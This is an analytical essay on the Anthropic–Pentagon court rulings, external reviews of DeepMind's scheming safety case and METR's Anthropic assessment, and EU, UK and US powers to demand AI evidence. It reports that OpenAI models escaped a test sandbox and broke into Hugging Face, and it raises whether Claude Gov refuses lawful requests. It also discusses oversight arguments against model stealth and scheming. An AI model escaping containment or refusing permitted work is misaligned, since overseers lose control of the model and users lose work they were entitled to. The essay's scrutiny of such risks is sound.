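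According to Lin's order, the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were purely contractual. The order said Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude could still refuse requests, because Anthropic shapes a model's behaviour in training, although it has no control over the model after delivery. But the refusals in the Washington record seem to have concerned other subjects. The Pentagon's main complaint was about contract terms, while the evidence that Claude had failed to perform concerned behaviour that came from training. The majority's argument is strongest if a company that holds a view strongly enough to put it in a contract is also likely to train its next model to reflect that view.

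The two courts also gave different accounts of why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. In California, the Pentagon said it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, and Lin concluded that Anthropic would still have been designated if it had accepted the terms. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. If Lin understood the government correctly, that refusal cannot fully explain the exclusion.

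Katsas appealed to constitutional authority, writing that in the American system "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. He did not say that judges are unable to understand AI.

### Disagreements that the statutes do not explain

The courts ruled in opposite ways on what counts as a supply-chain risk because the two laws differ. That difference does not explain why they also disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a principal reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted over the contract term, not the company's support for regulating AI.

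The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which contained the angriest language and went furthest beyond anything the military needed. An exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems is easier to explain without a wish to punish. The proposal that deference should follow expertise would draw the line in roughly the same place, because courts would defer on operational choices and examine penalties closely. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so it is hard to believe that he had one motive under section 3252 and another under the 2018 Act.

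The courts also differed on notice. Lin held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, since the government had shown no urgency. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. By then Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider, the Pentagon had issued its decision in June, and the judges had taken further written arguments. Hearing from a company after excluding it is less useful than hearing from it before, particularly when the secretary has already publicly declared his decision final.

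### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 Act. She wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk, but this must be a mistake, because she would then have agreed with the majority on the main question.

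Her reading has a practical advantage. A buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it, test for it or choose another product, and the Pentagon can do all three under its ordinary purchasing rules. It cannot plan around a hidden flaw, so Congress might want a special power to exclude the supplier quickly. But knowing about a restriction does not remove it, and a contractor may have built Claude into a system the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon argued in California that its ordinary powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin found that Michael's memo had not mentioned this concern and that existing rules seemed to cover it.

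Under Henderson's reading, a court would have to ask whether a supplier was concealing something. Judges are used to questions about honesty, and in this case both sides agreed on what Anthropic had disclosed. With a less open company, a court might have to decide the technical question of whether a model's odd behaviour came from a hidden instruction or an ordinary error.

### What the outside briefs contributed

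Many non-parties filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, former security officials, and OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity. The docket lists only one such brief for the government filed before the May hearing, from Thayer.

Such briefs can bring expertise to a court cheaply, although they usually support one side and nobody cross-examines the people who write them. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies filed one. They were well placed to explain whether a developer could hide a trigger from the Pentagon's testers, but the passages Lin quoted warn that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand AI and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Lin used the brief to show that these actions would deter others from speaking,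 which is one element of a retaliation claim. She took her account of the technology from Anthropic's own staff.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the judges to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

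In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides asked the court to pause the appeal to wait for the Washington ruling, and it did. Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, list that case as still open in October.

Both rulings are in effect for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider bans. The full D.C. Circuit could change this by adopting Henderson's reading of "manipulate". Anthropic would then win without any judge deciding how often Claude Gov refuses a lawful request or whether the Pentagon's tests could detect a sabotaged model.

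## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety arguments

In the Anthropic litigation, neither court heard from an independent expert on AI. Specialists have meanwhile begun to review AI companies' own safety arguments, with very different access to evidence in two reviews from 2026. One team examined a Google DeepMind safety case using only published material. The other, from the evaluator METR, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded the team.

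### Six reviewers and a published safety case

Six people from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London reviewed DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's time. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

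Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then applied Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step if correct. The case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Two members each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the company's conclusion.

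A careful reader with no knowledge of AI could see some of the gaps the reviewers found. The safety case never defines "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It doesn't make clear whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and safeguards around it. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also doesn't explain what would make it out of date. The safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively improving because they also make products more useful.

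The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had failed to do this work or had done it without publishing it. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model, or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of their criticisms are harsh, since few research papers include the full hazard analysis that engineers expect for an aircraft. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, though this openness also gave them more to criticise.

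Most of their recommendations concern what a developer should give reviewers, including a statement of which decision the case supports, a definition of the harm, a description of the system and where it will run, and the developer's analysis of what could go wrong. They also recommend that reviewers make their own list of ways that harm could occur and compare it with the developer's. When the team did this, it concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming, a possibility the DeepMind case does not appear to cover.

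### One claim traced to its evidence

DeepMind's case rests partly on the claim that a scheming model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers found that this claim depends on another, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reasoning is that if ordinary employees cannot cause such harm, a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do so.

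DeepMind labelled the evidence for the supporting claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. The paragraph contained no worked example, case study or data, so they treated it as an intuitive analogy.

They then searched for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither failure required exceptional stealth, because ordinary controls at both companies failed to stop a single bad change.

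The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, but it would then have to narrow its claim, because the current wording covers anything people under oversight might do. A better reply would be that Google's controls are stricter than those of the other two companies. Judging that would require examining Google's controls, which the reviewers had not done.

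If severe harm does not require both stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), showing that a model lacks one of them does not show that it is safe, and better test results would not fix the argument. A judge could check the claim without a technical adviser and find that the evidence for it is missing, much as Judge Boasberg checked the Pentagon's report on WuXi against its sources. A judge would be less likely to know whether the tests actually measured stealth.

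Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the test results with confirmation theory, which asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without some ability fails a test 95% of the time, and that a model with the ability fails it 40% of the time because the testers gave it a clumsy set-up. The ratio is

0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4.

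A reviewer who began undecided would then be about 70% confident that a model that failed the test lacked the ability. The two reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. Someone has to supply the second percentage, usually without good data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before a company has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in this way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. That is about six months of one person's time, less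 than twice what the DeepMind review took, so the two reviews differed more in access than in labour.

METR saw measurements from the training of Anthropic's models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for future models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR calling its information pipeline "relatively narrow" and notes that Anthropic denied a small number of METR's data requests.

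METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a checkable answer, and METR does not know whether messier work has sped up as much. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some of its staff disagreed with one another, and the conclusion is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

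The main published measurement uses an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. METR's estimates using other reasonable methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which better shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

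METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and that estimate is right, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Staff interviews and polls supported the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, as METR had found in earlier research. Even if workers produce far more code, the company's models can improve only twice as fast, because research may have to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to have a good idea.

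### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had already criticised how Anthropic handled this subject. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR found that a staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the research alone.

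By August that chance had become the main issue. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In its public risk report that month, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

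The private version, which METR read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

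METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as METR's longer assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with a best estimate of 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. METR needed little expertise to see this once it had both versions. Similarly, the Justice Department's inspector general found the errors in the Carter Page applications by comparing them with the FBI's files.

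Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for the company's safety policy, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, but did not address the criticism of the August wording. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later stated in a securities filing that it had crossed its threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models. The filing therefore does not establish whether the July models had crossed it.

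### What a reader can check in the redacted version

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, and METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Like the list of secret documents that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its staff produce in the Diablo Canyon dispute, the table at least lets outsiders see what kinds of evidence are missing.

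A reader can check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence that remains, and can compare the trend in test scores with public data. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by what he found. But the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores that count against this view come from models that outsiders cannot test.

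The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, Ord calculated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the test scores were the only evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, and that they were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Ord can't check whether Shlegeris is right because he can't see the rest of the evidence.

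METR also got a figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Choosing between these explanations requires information about how companies train their models, which most readers do not have.

Readers cannot verify the 80% share or METR's finding that no serious bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR was unsure about bottlenecks, since its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

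If a government agency cited METR's estimate when it restricted the training of new models, a judge with only the redacted version could confirm that METR had disclosed its uncertainty and that the agency had not exaggerated the result. That might be enough for the judge to find the agency's decision reasonable, but not to decide independently whether progress had doubled.

The full version would be of limited help to a judge. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. A judge would learn most by hearing METR questioned by another specialist who had also read all 100 pages.

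McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing those details could increase the risk METR was studying. But readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for that reason or to protect Anthropic's trade secrets. A second reviewer could read the full report in private and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing the redacted details.

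### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale of how much confidence an audit deserves. In a basic audit, the first level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and looks mainly at one AI system. In January 2026 they considered this the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole.

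The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors take less for granted at each higher level, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's assessment is hard to place on this scale because its access went well beyond what the first level requires, but it examined one question instead of the whole company, and much of its data came from Anthropic. The DeepMind review used no private evidence, so it was closer to expert criticism of a publication than to an audit.

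An auditor at the higher levels might need to see a model's internal workings, training records and minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly. But the auditor would then have to trust the system's summaries, which would be a problem if the company had built it.

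Outside reviewers need expertise in testing AI models, computer security, safety and corporate governance, and few organisations have all four. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect some auditors to work in groups or hire subcontractors. The two reviews from 2026 suggest it would be useful to combine the DeepMind team's skill in analysing safety arguments with METR's skill in analysing a developer's data. The first skill would have helped a reader of Anthropic's August report ask what "not yet" was based on, but answering that question required the second.

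Audits also go out of date quickly, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. METR's estimate, for instance, applies to October 2026. A court that took a year to reach a judgment would be looking at evidence about models the company had probably replaced.

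### Keeping the reviewer independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they review. METR meets the simplest test of independence because it is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic. But AI companies give it access to models and free tokens (the units they use to measure model use), which METR says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluation. An evaluator that cannot study AI without continued access has some reason not to anger the companies that provide it.

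Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between an AI company and an auditor. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient auditor. The proposal includes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that review AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit from more demand for it.

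The terms companies have agreed to so far vary widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only small changes after hearing its comments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is allowed to say how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

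| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Published documents | Anything it had not published |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| The pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Non-public information |
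| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and researchers | Confidential information, on request |

OpenAI's agreement also bars Apollo from publishing information from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or careless remark. It also gives the company a say over evidence from an employee who contradicts it, although Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

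### Consent and candour

All of these reviews depended on a company choosing to publish or share evidence. A company can decline a review, limit its subject, refuse a request for data or decide not to invite the same people again. A reviewer who knows this may soften a criticism, and readers would never see the original wording. METR's record is some evidence against this concern, because it publicly faulted Anthropic in May and Anthropic had given it far more access by August.

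However, the November result was not clearly bad for Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish that finding is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a finding that threatened a product launch.

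Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much Anthropic has disclosed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes the August report as full of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to reveal, while assuming that it had not silently left out the worst. The private version was even more candid. If Anthropic had expected a regulator or an opposing lawyer to read its internal estimates, it might not have written that it had plausibly passed a factor of two, and its lawyers might have answered METR's questions narrowly instead of letting researchers speak for themselves.

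This is a drawback of compulsion, but the August report also shows the limits of voluntary candour. Anthropic was franker about its doubts with METR than with the public, and readers learned of the difference only because METR had the right to report its conclusions. Much of the openness that people attribute to goodwill therefore depends on the reviewer's right to publish. Anthropic could agree to that right in advance without making its staff more guarded in private.

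Legal duties do not guarantee candour either. The US government, for example, gave the surveillance court a wrong account of upstream collection. A reviewer with the power to demand documents would still need to talk to the people who trained the models, as METR did.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, which asked for it. Even if Anthropic were completely candid, the need for consent would also let a developer with more to hide avoid review by not inviting anyone. Outsiders would then have to judge that developer's safety case from whatever it publishes, as the six reviewers did with DeepMind's.

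## Regulators and state evaluators: who may demand the evidence and who can read it

METR read Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic invited it to. The European Union's AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents from AI developers and test their models. Government testers in Britain and the United States mostly depend on agreements with the developers. But the British team is larger and has more technical staff than the AI Office, so it is better staffed to read the evidence, even though it has less power to demand it.

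### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

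Most of these developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models by the time they release it in the EU. The report resembles a safety case because it gives the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the full report unless national security law requires redactions, while the public may see only a summary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office would have to rely on the Act itself to get the same evidence from Meta.

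Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. The developer must answer, and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. This makes carefully worded answers riskier. For example, if Anthropic gave the Commission only its public statement from August, "not yet by a factor of 2", and left out its private estimate, the answer might count as incomplete.

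The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lists what testers may ask for: the source code, the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Their access can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, because the developer could otherwise learn the questions and train the next version to pass them.

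The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act and serious damage is likely.

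All these powers are in force in December 2026, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests, one about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients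 and notes that both had admitted their models attacked other companies during tests that went wrong.

Those incidents also exposed a gap in the EU AI Act. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The same doubt could arise over models that a company keeps for its own use, which may be its most capable.

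### Forty specialists and a panel of sixty

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in a reply to the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

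If each study needed as many staff as METR's at Anthropic, the 38-person safety team could run about 15 at a time, leaving no one for its other work of reading safety reports, questioning developers and preparing cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since the most serious risks come from those models.

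Pay makes it hard for the EU AI Office to recruit more specialists. In 2025 it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The AI Office also hires only EU citizens, and its hiring process takes months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. At least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

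The AI Office's safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* describes the current head, Matthieu Delescluse, as a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Like a judge with good technical advisers, he can test his advisers' reasoning but depends on them to notice what is missing from a developer's report.

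The Commission has tried to fill gaps in its expertise with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation.

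The panel has much less access than the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a panel member who leads a task ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and whether the data would be safe. Only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues working on it may read what the developer supplies. An alert, however, needs a majority of the whole panel, so at least 31 members may have to support it when only three of them have read the evidence. Restricting access limits leaks, but the other members must trust their colleagues' summary, much as the public had to trust METR's.

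The Commission may also appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months, and any resources the experts and developers share. The developer can object that an expert is not independent. These rules would not automatically exclude an evaluator that gets free use of models from the companies it studies, but the Commission would have to weigh that relationship. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can check advanced models without relying on developers' reports.

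### How a developer can answer secret evidence

Article 78 of the AI Act requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess how well they protect sensitive data before appointing them. Much of the secret material in a case will belong to the developer under investigation, which already knows it. But the file may also contain a rival's test results or documents from another company, and the developer may need these to defend itself.

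Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives every document the findings mention, with confidential passages redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, provided they do not reveal the contents to anyone else, including their client. They may still discuss the case with the client, which a British special advocate generally may not do after seeing the secret evidence. The lawyers can also consult the technical experts, who have read the same file.

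The Commission may withhold a document even from the outside lawyers and experts if the harm from disclosure would outweigh its benefit to the defence. They also cannot see the internal papers of the Commission or its scientific panel. If panel members disagreed about whether a test was sound, the developer might never learn of it.

The rules also discourage excessive redaction. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

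### How the EU courts would review a fine or a ban

A developer can challenge a fine or a restriction on its model in the General Court in Luxembourg and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. All the judges are lawyers. Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, which they may cancel, reduce or increase. They review the technical findings behind either decision more narrowly.

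The usual test comes from competition law. Microsoft had refused to give rivals the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the court said it would overturn a complex technical assessment only for a manifest error. But it also had to check that the evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, included all the relevant data, and could support the Commission's conclusion. If the Commission withdrew a model because of a result like the invented trial with 80 novices, and that evidence failed these checks, the judges could annul the decision without forming their own view of the model.

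Judges can also ask whether the officials' advisers knew the subject. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty. The Commission refused because its expert group thought a European instrument would do equally well. The Court of Justice learned that the Commission always followed this group's advice. The Court found no evidence that the group's members had the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geographical sciences, and it declared the decision invalid. The judges reasoned that when courts leave technical assessments to officials, the officials must examine the facts carefully, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons.

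That ruling could cause trouble for a small AI Office whose specialists mostly come from cybersecurity. If the Office banned a model for helping people make a virus, and nobody who advised it understood virology, a court could annul the ban without knowing any virology. The Office could protect itself by appointing a virologist as an outside expert before deciding.

The leading EU judgment on secret evidence, *Commission v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, concerned sanctions. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations Security Council had linked to al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the facts support at least one reason sufficient to justify the measure, and that the authorities bear the burden of proving it. The authorities may not use secrecy to keep evidence from the judges, and if they choose not to produce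 it, the court decides without it. The judges also decide whether withholding evidence from the other side is justified. If it is, they can order a summary and give the evidence less weight because the other side could not answer it. Kadi won because most of the allegations were specific enough to answer but the authorities had produced no evidence for them.

*Kadi II* relied on the right to effective judicial protection, which companies also have, so a developer could probably invoke the judgment. A US trial judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of DJI without reading the redacted reason for it. A judge applying *Kadi II* would have had to ask for the evidence behind that reason or disregard the reason.

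The General Court also has a special procedure, under Article 105 of its rules, for material whose disclosure could harm the security of the EU or its member states, or their international relations. The party that holds the material gives it to the court and explains why the other side should not see it. The judges then decide whether it is relevant and whether the secrecy is justified. If they cannot rule without it, they may rely on it even though the other side has not read it, but only as far as strictly necessary. They must also take account of the other side's inability to respond.

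A company could not use this procedure merely to protect its trade secrets, but a member state's intelligence about how terrorists planned to use a model might well qualify. The rules provide no special advocate, so the judges would have to think of the technical objections themselves. They can commission an expert report, and would have good reason to if the case depended on a secret AI test.

### Testing by agreement in London and Washington

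The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test models largely by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. A government needs no agreement to test a model whose developer has published its weights. In 2025 CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own computers.

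Both bodies can combine a developer's confidential data with the government's classified knowledge of threats, which few private evaluators can do. A developer may also speak more openly to testers who cannot fine it. But the developer can refuse their requests, and their findings bind no one. A court would normally review those findings only if another part of government used them to justify a decision, such as an export ban. The testers' methods, which the developer might not have seen before, would then matter a great deal.

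The British institute's April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a state tester may publish. The institute reported that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It disclosed that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended one. It did not publish transcripts of the attempts. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) count this evaluation among an unusually large set of public documents about Mythos. They conclude that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key parts of its risk report and relied substantially on internal methods.

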